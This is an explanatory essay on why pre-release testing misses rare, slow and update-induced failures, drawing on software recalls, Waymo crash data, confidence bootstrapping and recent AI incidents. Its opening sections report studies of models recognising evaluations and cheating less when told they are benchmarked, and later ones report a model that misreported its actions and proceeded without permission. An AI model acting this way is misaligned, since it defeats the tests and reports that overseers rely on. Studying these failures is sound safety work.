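In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked copies of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of the model's work into tests and real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Their reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would notice one unprompted.

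Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

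*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment on one test environment designed to tempt models to cheat. When the instructions stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. An upgrade can therefore invalidate a test that used to work. If these figures held more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its rate of cheating about fivefold, although the same test would have been almost accurate for its predecessor.

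OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, while giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. Because test results can be better or worse than results in real use, a tester can't treat them as a best case or a worst case.

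### Replaying real work

One way to make tests harder for a model to recognize is to build them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

They used the replies to predict how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, then compared the predictions with real use. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 replies per 100,000, and the actual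 rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and changes in what users asked mattered less.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that the new version would misbehave exactly as often as the old one was about as accurate overall as the simulation and took far less computation. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The old version's record is thus a good guide unless an upgrade changes behaviour a lot, in which case replaying real work is more valuable.

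Replay doesn't remove the testing limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of including at least one such failure is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the estimate for this, which is importance sampling again. This method would still miss a new failure that no old conversation could provoke.

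The server agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its commands change the servers. Letting an untested candidate run those commands on live machines could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI simulated about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, using another AI model to generate the results each command would have produced. When a model compared real and simulated sessions, it initially picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator was given access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past command results and read-only versions of network services.

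The company could replay two years of the incumbent's jobs in this way. But each replay starts from a situation that the incumbent created and covers only the candidate's next turn. If the candidate's own decisions fill a disk or corrupt its notes over several months, these replays will not reach the failure. OpenAI, which paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, now recommends tests that match real runs in length as well as content.

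## Records of deployed systems: rare, slow and change-induced defects

Defects that testing should in theory miss also occur in deployed systems. IBM's customers reported faults so rare that each would occur on a single machine about once in thousands of years. A missile battery failed because it had been running for too long. Regulators have recalled medical devices and aircraft because of changes to software that had worked, and AI companies have published similar accounts of their own updates. These records are good evidence that such defects exist but much weaker evidence of how common they are, because they include only the defects that somebody noticed and seldom state how much the systems were used without failure.

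### Faults that cause one failure in 5,000 years

The best-known data on rare faults come from Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of IBM's large software systems. Ladkin explains that Adams worked from design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would occur on a given machine only about once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years.

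That is a failure rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and a 1,000-hour test would have roughly one chance in 44,000 of exposing such a fault. IBM learned of these faults because many customers ran the same software. Across 5,000 machines, such a fault causes about one failure a year.

One such fault hardly matters to a single user, but a large program can contain many. A thousand of them would together make each machine fail about every five years, and removing the fault behind one failure would leave the other 999. Littlewood and Strigini therefore cite Adams's figures as dramatic support for their explanation of why debugging gives diminishing returns.

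A third of a program's faults need not cause a third of its failures, so Ladkin's further conclusion, that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of the failures, doesn't follow. Suppose a program has 300 faults, and 100 of them are of the 5,000-year kind. Together, those 100 would cause one failure every 50 years, while a single fault that causes one failure a year would cause 50 in the same time. Adams found that users gained most from removing a fairly small number of high-rate faults, which showed up early in a program's life. But if any failure could be catastrophic, one every 50 years may still be far too many.

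Adams's data also leave out faults that no customer had yet encountered. Some of those were probably even rarer, so the true share of very rare faults may have been higher than a third.

Adams asked whether users should install a fix for a fault that has not yet caused them any trouble. Installing the fix takes work, and it may contain a new fault. He concluded that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical user would do better to leave most newly found faults alone until they caused a problem.

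Suppose that a fix removes a 5,000-year fault but has a 1% chance of adding one that causes a failure every year. On each machine, the fix prevents 0.0002 failures a year and adds an average of 0.01, which is fifty times as many. It would prevent more failures than it caused only if the chance of a bad fix were below 1 in 5,000. As the remaining faults become rarer, each fix prevents fewer failures, while the risk of a mistake stays about the same. That is why fixes to some large programs eventually do as much harm as good. If the server agent repaired every fault it found in its own code, however rare, it could easily make itself less reliable.

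### How often changes add faults

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those cases (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after its first release. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *General Principles of Software Validation*, has a separate section on validating software after a change.

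The 79% is a share of recalls. A manufacturer cannot use it to estimate how likely the next change is to be faulty, because the FDA did not count the changes that caused no recall. If manufacturers made 20,000 changes in those years, about 1% of them led to a recall, but if they made 200,000, only about 0.1% did.

The FDA's figure shows that most of the software defects serious enough for a recall were absent from the version the manufacturer first sold, so tests of that version could not have found them. The figure does not show that a change is riskier than a first release. Changes caused 192 software recalls and original versions caused 50, a ratio of nearly four to one. We would expect that ratio if the average device had about four changes, each exactly as risky as the first release. If the average device had forty changes, each was only about a tenth as risky.

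In 2011, Zuoning Yin and colleagues estimated how often fixes are faulty by sampling fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems, including Linux. Depending on the system, at least 15% to 24% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of operations that run at the same time. Programmers who had never worked on the affected files before made about a quarter of the incorrect fixes.

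These percentages overstate the share of fixes that made things worse, because some of the incorrect fixes only failed to remove the original bug completely. They also omit fixes whose faults nobody had discovered. Still, they roughly suggest that a typical fix is more likely than not to do no harm, so the cautious 50% confidence in a bug fix that Littlewood and colleagues proposed looks too low for operating systems. The percentages are far from supporting the 99% confidence that an assessor would need for a strong claim.

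### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. Neither Airbus nor the European regulator, EASA, named the flight, but Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* links the event to a JetBlue aircraft flying from Cancún to Newark. EASA says that the aircraft briefly lost a limited amount of altitude, that the autopilot stayed engaged, and that the rest of the flight was uneventful. Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that the JetBlue aircraft diverted to Tampa and that some passengers went to hospital.

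Airbus's preliminary assessment pointed to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control its pitch and roll. The company said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The computer was running version L104.

On 28 November, four weeks after the event, EASA issued an emergency order, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025). Airlines had to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight so that it ran the earlier version, L103+. An aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do this. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* puts the number of affected aircraft at more than 6,000. The FAA imposed the same requirement in the United States, which it published in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

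In July 2026, EASA replaced its order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which keeps the ban on L104 in affected aircraft and permits other approved versions besides L103+. EASA says that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevator far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

The evidence that an update introduced the fault is strong but indirect. The remedy was to go back to the previous version, which makes sense only if that version was safer. But EASA calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor", and the 2026 directive does not explain what L104 changed or mention radiation. The danger also depended on the aircraft's configuration, since both directives require the replacement only on aircraft in certain configurations and other aircraft could keep L104.

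If Airbus is right about the cause, a ground test could have found the fault only if it corrupted the computer's memory. Radiation, like the GPS signal in Ladkin and Littlewood's example, is an input that testers can easily overlook.

A failure rate calculated from the single event depends on how many hours aircraft had flown with L104, which EASA's 2026 directive doesn't give. If 6,000 aircraft fly eight hours a day, they accumulate about 1.4 million hours in a month and 35 million in two years. One event would suggest a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour after a month of such flying, but about 3 × 10⁻⁸ after two years. The fleet may also have had smaller upsets that the autopilot corrected and nobody reported.

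### Defects that depend on running time

On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running continuously for about 100 hours. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's software calculated time.

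The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary arithmetic can't represent one tenth exactly, and the 24-bit value in the computer was too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, so the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels at about 1,700 metres per second, so it covers more than half a kilometre in that time, and the radar was searching the wrong place. After eight hours the clock error would have been less than 0.03 seconds, in which a Scud travels about 46 metres. The investigators reported that the battery would lose its target after about 20 hours. Eight-hour tests would have missed the failure however many were run, but a tester who measured the clock error in one of them could have predicted it.

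Data from Israel had shown the Army two weeks before the attack that the system lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous use. Restarting the battery would have reset the clock. The Army had warned its users against "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

In 2015 the FAA told airlines to switch off the electrical power of their Boeing 787s periodically. After 248 days of continuous power, a counter in each generator control unit would overflow and put the unit into a fail-safe mode. If all four main units had started at the same time, they would shut down together and the aircraft would lose its AC power, even in flight. Having four units gave no protection in that case, because they all ran the same program and had been on for the same length of time.

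The FAA didn't describe the counter, but 248 days matches a common design. A counter overflows after its capacity multiplied by the length of one tick. A signed 32-bit counter can count up to about 2³¹, so if it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows after

2³¹ × 0.01 seconds ≈ 21.5 million seconds ≈ 248.6 days

The table gives the same calculation for two other common counters.

| Counter | One tick | Time to overflow |
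|---|---|---|
| Unsigned 32-bit | 1 millisecond | 49.7 days |
| Signed 32-bit | 10 milliseconds | 248.6 days |
| Signed 32-bit | 1 second | 68 years |

A millisecond counter shut down the radio system of air traffic controllers near Los Angeles in September 2004, after technicians missed one of the restarts they were supposed to do every 30 days. Restarting does not help with the last kind of counter in the table, which many older programs use to store the number of seconds since the start of 1970. It will overflow on 19 January 2038.

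Boeing found the generator fault in the laboratory before it had caused an accident, so testing can sometimes find slow defects.

Many slow defects have no fixed onset. *Software ageing* is the gradual decline of a program as it runs, for example because it fails to release memory it has finished with, leaves files locked or accumulates rounding errors. If the server agent's candidate loses a megabyte of memory an hour and has 8,000 megabytes to spare, it will run out after 8,000 hours, or about 11 months. A 1,000-hour test uses only an eighth of the spare memory, so the leak will cause no failures during the test, but a tester who measures free memory will see it falling steadily and can estimate when it will run out. This works only for a resource that the tester thinks to measure and that declines at a predictable rate.

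The usual remedy for ageing is a planned restart, which engineers call *rejuvenation*. It treats the symptoms of faults that nobody has identified, so it is useful to an agent that can't rule out such faults. But safety then depends on the restart happening, as the Los Angeles technicians found.

### AI updates that passed their tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update came to be released.

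OpenAI had run automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Internal experts had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by how people rate and use them.

None of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the A/B test results were positive because users liked the update. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It was therefore using people's approval both to train the model and to test it, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

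Some of the experts had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results from users. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision. Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More trials of the same kind would not have helped, because the fault wasn't rare. OpenAI lacked a test oracle that would mark a flattering answer as wrong. It also found that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. An agent that tests the parts of an upgrade separately could likewise miss a fault caused by their combination.

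An AI service can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic explains in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) that three faults in the systems that run its Claude models lowered the quality of their answers in August and early September 2025. The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16%.

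Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The decline would have been hard to detect anyway because the fault affected a small share of requests. If the fault cut the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 40%, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the average success rate would fall by only 0.32 percentage points. A tester would need about 125,000 questions on each version for that drop to be twice its standard error. When the affected share peaked at 16%, about 300 questions on each version would have been enough, but only if they passed through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

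Another of the three faults had been present for months. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most probable *token*, the word or word fragment that a model writes next. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of selecting the most probable tokens, and removing it exposed users to that bug. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, depending on which other operations ran alongside it and whether debugging tools were on.

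InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was surprised at the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component at a time. He criticised Anthropic for planning to rely even more on evaluations of the whole model. He has a point, since a test that compared the approximate method with an exact one might have exposed the error. But a bug that depends on the surrounding operations could disappear when a tester isolates the component.

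### Cases from 2026

Three more changes caused complaints in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic describes a different kind of testing failure for each change.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default. Internal tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic thought the trade-off was worthwhile, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

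The second change contained a slow defect. To save time, Anthropic meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Only a test that left a session idle for at least an hour could have triggered the bug. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most sessions. Even after users complained, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

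When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which code to examine and doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms.

The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing and went into service on 16 April. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

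Many of Anthropic's staff had been using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one (InfoQ, 2026), so their experience was partly evidence about a different program. Some of the best outside evidence came from a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed the records of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool uses. Unlike most users who complained, she reported how much use her complaint was based on.

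Some faults grow from one version to the next and may look harmless in each. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. This didn't seem alarming, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Answers in that style therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other answers.

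The reward used to train the Nerdy personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. The habit spread to answers in other styles, and OpenAI reinforced it by training on some of the models' own answers. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

Goblins do little harm, but a self-upgrading agent could pick up a worse habit in the same way. If each upgrade made the server agent 20% more likely to skip a safety check, a comparison with the previous version might easily miss the change. After ten upgrades, the agent would skip the check about six times as often as the original. To detect this, the company would have to compare each candidate with a much older version as well as the previous one.

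Testing before release stops some bad updates. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release, although it had improved in other ways. The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to block releases over problems such as deception, even when other results looked good.

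Companies seldom publish details of the candidates they reject or the updates that cause no complaints, so outsiders can't easily work out what share of AI updates do harm. OpenAI reported making five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the sycophantic update was one of the five and the others did no harm, one update in five was bad. With so few updates, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of bad updates runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

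## Fleet operation: reliability that can be shown only after release

IBM learned about its 5,000-year faults because thousands of customers ran the same software. Any product with enough users builds up more hours of operation than a test programme could. Driverless cars are a well-documented example, because US operators must report crashes to the government and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven.

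Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the American death rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02 per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.3 million hours of driving, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which Butler and Finelli would call only moderate reliability. By the zero-failure bound, a single car would still have to drive continuously for about 1,100 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

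Strigini (2021) cites a well-known 2016 estimate by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Using the slightly higher death rate of the time, they calculated that the same demonstration would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier, its fleet covers Kalra and Paddock's distance in about 16 months. But Waymo could not use these miles to decide whether to put driverless cars on the road, because the cars drove them after that decision. Waymo approves each software release beforehand based on a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether its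 approval process works.

There is a good argument for releasing some systems before such evidence exists. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument depends on the alternative being dangerous. The system the server agent would replace has run for two years without a serious failure, so the company loses much less by waiting.

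### What the crash record supports

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages imply roughly these counts for the 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
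| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for the count of three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

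Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined an earlier part of the record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They used Waymo's own mileage figures and the crash reports that operators must file, and counted a crash if they judged from its description that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

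Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's figure. This agreement is reassuring because the two analyses count so differently. Waymo includes every reported injury, raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It finds 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues find 0.28 against 1.49.

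Part of the reduction in injuries occurred because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. The benefit also varied by city. In San Francisco, the rate of all police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than for human drivers. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes.

More miles have since helped answer some questions that the smaller record left open. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a count compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. With more than five times the mileage, Waymo now reports nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

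It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

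At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. That rate is about twice the national death rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, Waymo would need to have been involved in no more than one fatal crash. A fleet whose true rate was half the human rate would have only about a one-in-five chance of meeting that limit.

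Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the software would reduce deaths, though simulated results may not hold on real roads.

### Whether the miles of earlier versions count

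All of these results combine many software releases. Waymo defends this by arguing that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers have long grouped several manufacturers' versions together when studying safety features such as automatic braking. More than four-fifths of its miles do date from after 2024. The combined record is a sound way to measure how Waymo's service has affected safety overall, which is the company's main question.

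The combined record is a poor guide to the safety of any one release. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every four weeks, so that each version drove 16 million miles, and one version had three times the usual rate of injury crashes. That version would have about 32 injury crashes instead of 11, which Waymo would surely notice if it looked at that version alone. In the combined record, the extra crashes would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 80%.

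Rarer outcomes would be hard to assess even if each version were assessed separately. At a rate of three serious crashes per 271.3 million miles, a typical version would average about 0.2 serious crashes in its four weeks. A version three times as dangerous would still have a 59% chance of having none.

Teoh and colleagues also combine releases, but they give results by year. The rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. With only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the fall could easily be due to chance. They note that earlier studies found reductions of 64% and 55%, and conclude that Waymo has maintained its safety as the technology has changed. That is fair evidence about Waymo's typical update. Whether the earlier miles count as evidence for the next update depends on the probability that the update did no harm, as with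 the server agent's incumbent.

### Starting with a small fleet

Aviation had this problem long before driverless cars did. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) estimates that an airliner type makes about 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime. Airbus's A320 series had already made more than 62 million. If software had caused no catastrophe in any of them, the record would support a claim of at most one catastrophe in about 21 million flights. At two hours a flight, that is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 24 times the civil aviation limit. The record also covers many versions of the software, and the 2025 recall suggests a later version can be worse than the one before.

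Rushby and colleagues argue that on the first day a regulator needs only enough confidence to cover perhaps the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, rather than the fleet's whole lifetime. If those flights go well, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this process *confidence bootstrapping* and calculate how much future operation each period of safe operation can support.

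The engineers first state a probability of perfection, P, based on how they developed and checked the software. If the software does have a fault, it fails on each flight with some unknown probability q. After r flights without a failure, the probability that the next n flights also go without one is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(r+n)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^r)

Since nobody knows q, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply conservative Bayesian inference and use whichever value makes the result lowest. Suppose the engineers are 98.3% sure that the software is perfect, and the aircraft has made 1,000 clean test flights. For the next 5,000 flights, the worst q is about 1 in 2,800. A fault like that has a 70% chance of staying hidden through the test flights, but only a one in six chance of staying hidden through the 5,000 that follow. With the worst q, the formula gives

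(0.983 + 0.017 × 0.116) / (0.983 + 0.017 × 0.70) ≈ 0.99

The regulator can therefore be 99% confident in the next 5,000 flights, which ten aircraft would complete in about five and a half months at three flights a day. That would bring the clean record to 6,000 flights, enough to support 30,000 more at the same confidence. Sixty aircraft could fly those in another five and a half months.

Each round carries a risk of up to 1%, but the total risk over all rounds can't exceed 1.7%, because perfect software never fails. The same limit would apply if the whole fleet entered service at once. Starting small helps because a fault, if there is one, will probably appear while few aircraft are flying, and the regulator can ground them.

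### How much depends on the prior

The table, from calculations by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, gives the probability of perfection that engineers need before the system starts operating, depending on how far ahead they want to predict.

| Next period, as a multiple of the clean record | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
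| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A period of failure-free operation adds a good deal of confidence to a claim about an equally long period. If the claim covers a period a hundred times longer, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior, as in Littlewood and Strigini's thousand-hour test.

Engineers have been badly wrong about such priors. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of systems that passed thorough assessments.

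Even a small doubt about the main claim can dominate the overall risk, so Strigini (2025) suggests looking for a backup claim in parts of the safety analysis that the main argument doesn't use. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the chance of an accident per mission is 10⁻⁷, but it would be 10⁻² if they were wrong. The overall chance is then about 10⁻³. Other evidence that the chance would be at most 10⁻⁴ even if they were wrong would reduce the overall chance to about 10⁻⁵. A backup claim matters most in the first round, when there is no clean record yet.

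Few engineers could defend a high probability of perfection for a road vehicle that depends on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues instead use the probability that the accident rate is below some very low bound. In their example, a developer is 80% sure that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in each stage of testing. A record without accidents then supports three times as much further driving. One car runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. By then the fleet has driven 13 car-months without an accident, which supports another 39 car-months, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

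The calculation treats a car that meets the bound as if it were perfect. At 10,000 kilometres a month, this is reasonable for about 100 car-months. By then, a car exactly at the bound would have a 1% chance of having had an accident. Beyond that, the developer needs new evidence for a lower bound, for example from more simulated driving.

A single accident caused by the software refutes the claim that it has no dangerous faults, but a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents. If a fleet averages one death per 100 million miles, there is about a 10% chance of a death in the first 10 million miles and a 50% chance by 70 million. An early death could therefore mean that a good fleet was unlucky or that the fleet is much worse than required. Bishop and colleagues say that their method can't yet distinguish the two. Ordinary accident statistics can do so once the fleet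 has driven many times these distances.

### When the fleet grows faster than its record

The formula measures operation in flights or vehicle-months, but a company plans in calendar time, and a growing fleet uses up its supported operation faster. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that run for two years in a restricted setting such as a mine or factory. With a multiple of five, their 120 clean vehicle-months support another 600, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If the owner instead adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and then ten a month keeps the supported period above 15 months.

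If the fleet grows at a steady rate from the start and k is the multiple, the supported period is

(√(k + 1) − 1) × the time since production began

For a k of 5, this period is about 1.45 times as long as the accident-free operation so far. A company that has added vehicles at a constant rate for a year without an accident is therefore covered for nearly another year and a half, whatever the rate. A sudden increase in production temporarily shortens the period. In another example, quadrupling the production rate after five years cuts the period from 7.2 years to 4.5, and it takes about three years to recover.

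These calculations assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a specialised vehicle in a mine, but not for consumer cars, which are often upgraded, unless their makers can show convincingly that each upgrade leaves safety no worse. In their 2026 work on driving software, Salako and Muhammad cite confidence bootstrapping as a way to contain risk early in deployment, and for vehicles that keep changing they point to the models of confidence in improvement.

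### A million copies of one agent

Confidence bootstrapping is useful if early exposure is small, someone notices the failures, and people can recover from the first ones. Suppose the company with the server agent sells it to a million customers and wants to release the candidate to all of them.

Factory output limits how many new aircraft can fly. A software company can send an upgrade to every customer in a day, so it has to set its own limit on how many copies run. A thousand copies running for a year without failure would accumulate only 8.8 million hours. If a failure-free record supports five times as many further hours, that allows another 44 million, which a million copies would use up in less than two days.

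A gradual release is feasible, however. If the company is 92% sure that the candidate has no serious fault and wants 95% confidence at each stage, 1,000 test hours without a failure justify 5,000 more hours of operation, or about 30 copies running for a week. The number of copies can then grow sixfold each week, passing a million in the seventh. A fault that causes a failure every thousand hours has a 37% chance of passing the original test. It would cause about five failures in the first week on 30 copies, but a thousand an hour on a million copies.

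The 92% figure is hard to defend for an AI agent, as it is for a road vehicle. The company might more plausibly claim that the candidate probably loses data no more than once in a million hours. It is reasonable to treat that rate as perfect reliability for about 10,000 hours of running, which a million copies would together complete in 36 seconds.

The server agent's failures are harder to notice than car crashes. A serious crash is obvious, but Teoh and colleagues still had to read hundreds of reports to decide which crashes to count, and they consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow. A customer of the server agent may not discover a lost backup for three months, so the company should count only hours that are at least three months old. None of the hours in the seven-week release would qualify. If the company waited three months after each stage, the candidate would take more than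 a year and a half to reach a million copies.

Some apparent successes are also ambiguous. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Likewise, if the server agent cancels a job that looks risky, the company would have to work out what would have happened otherwise to know whether the cancellation was needed.

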